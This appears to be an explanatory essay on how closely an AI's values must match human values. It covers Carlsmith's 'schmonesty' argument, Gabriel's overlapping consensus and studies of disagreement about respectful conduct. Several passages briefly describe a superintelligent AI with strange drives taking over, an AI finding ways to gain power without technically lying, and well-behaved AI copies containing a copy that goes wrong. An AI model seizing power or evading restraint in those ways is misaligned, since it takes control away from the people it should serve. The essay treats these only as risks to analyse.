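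A second reader answers that population growth is harmless because most people care about others at least a little, and that adding billions who would cheat whenever it was safe would be a disaster. The first replies that even selfish people mostly obey the law and trade honestly, since cheats get caught. The exchange shows that different values aren't harmful in themselves. But newborns grow up to be about as powerful as everyone else, and others can punish them. The objection doesn't address Carlsmith's worry, which is an agent that nobody can restrain.

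One person's values can also refer to another's. If Ruth wants Omar to have whatever he wants, her power is no threat to him, even if their tastes differ greatly. An AI with a lasting wish for people to have what they want wouldn't need a copy of all human values, but it would still need that motive.

Carlsmith argues that being safe with unlimited power is an extreme standard. He still thinks people are less dangerous to one another than an AI that wants only paperclips, and that many would use unlimited power far better. People live together partly because they share norms and partly because nobody has complete control. Humans are therefore a precedent for coexistence between minds with somewhat different values and limited power, but advanced AI may not have such limits.

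### How much agreement is enough

In a 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith argues that if no human is safe with unlimited power, requiring an AI to have exactly the right values may be the wrong aim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AI with strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world people would find worthless. Carlsmith accepts that strange long-term goals would be disastrous if an AI pursued them without limit, but he argues that an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power doesn't need perfect ones.

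Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is safe if those cases never arise, or if its behavior in them is odd but harmless. Similarly, image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would make and still recognize cats reliably enough to be useful.

This lowers the standard considerably, but by how much depends on how many dangerous situations an AI faces. If schmonesty leads to disaster in one dangerous situation in 1,000, an AI that faces 1,000 of them independently has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Carlsmith suggests that well-behaved copies of an AI could help contain a copy that occasionally goes wrong, but this would work only if they don't all go wrong together. An AI with ambitious goals might also find a way to gain power without technically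 lying. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI that is smarter than people.

Political philosophers have long asked how people with different values can live under common rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies their work to AI, distinguishing the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best values for a whole society or the world. John Rawls held that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live but can still agree on principles for a particular area of life, each for their own reasons. For example, two people might agree on what to do with a lost wallet but give different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

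Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but it only rules out some actions and gives an AI no guidance on choosing among the rest. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

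Rawls's approach carries over to AI only in part. It assumes that the parties are free and equal, and Gabriel uses it to find principles that people could accept for governing AI, not to describe a bargain between people and machines. Still, it suggests a reasonable standard: an AI's values must overlap with people's enough for it to act acceptably, and the overlap must last when circumstances change.

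The overlap also has to be in conduct, not only in words. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which mostly converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but interpreted them very differently. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, found similar disagreement about the meaning of respect when they asked 21 people whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. Between them, participants used 12 criteria, such as whether it stayed in its own orchard or picked up litter, and only two people used exactly the same set.

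That sounds like almost total disagreement, but 12 criteria can form 4,096 different sets, so exact matches would be rare even among people who mostly agreed. Blair and colleagues also calculated a better measure,

overlap = criteria both people use / criteria at least one of them uses

which averaged 0.36. Two people who each use four criteria and have two in common would score 0.33. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the average was 0.46. They also agreed more often in their verdicts. A program trained on everyone's verdicts about respect did no better than chance at predicting individual answers, so an instruction to "be respectful" would leave an AI with a good deal to guess.

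### Different pictures of the same situation

Some disagreements about conduct may not come from different values. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, proposes that apparent conflicts of value begin in how people represent a situation. Attention and memory are limited, so each person thinks about only some features of an event. In the same public controversy, one person may see a safety risk and another a threat to civil rights. Takahashi wants AI to help people translate between these representations and to show what gets lost in translation, without pushing everyone towards one view. Having different representations is useful because each reveals errors that others miss.

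The paper is theoretical and has no experiments showing how common such conflicts are. But the idea fits some cross-cultural evidence. On Yasawa, directing people's attention to thoughts instead of actions changed how they judged accidents. To test the idea more generally, researchers could have two people who disagree describe the case until each accepts the other's description, then ask for their verdicts again. If they now agree, the disagreement was cognitive. Piet would still keep the wallet, because he and Helen already describe the situation the same way.

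If Takahashi is right, some differences that look motivational are really cognitive, and better communication could reduce them. But unfamiliar ways of thinking in AI would then be more of a concern, because a system with good motives could still do harm if its picture of a situation left out something people care about.

In *Beneficial Misalignment*, an essay on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Cheung (2026) argues that researchers should align what AI achieves with human goals and stop expecting it to process information as brains do. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a human had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. The move helped AlphaGo win, and a program that had to think like a person would probably have missed it.

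Cheung is writing about ability, though, and the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas no such rules determine whether an AI has good values. Developers can check its conduct only in the cases they test. Ruth and Omar act identically whenever the wallet belongs to an innocent owner, so someone who had seen only those cases would need to know their reasons to predict what they would do with a thief's wallet. Similarly, even developers who care only about what an AI does need to understand how it makes decisions in order to predict what it will do in new situations.
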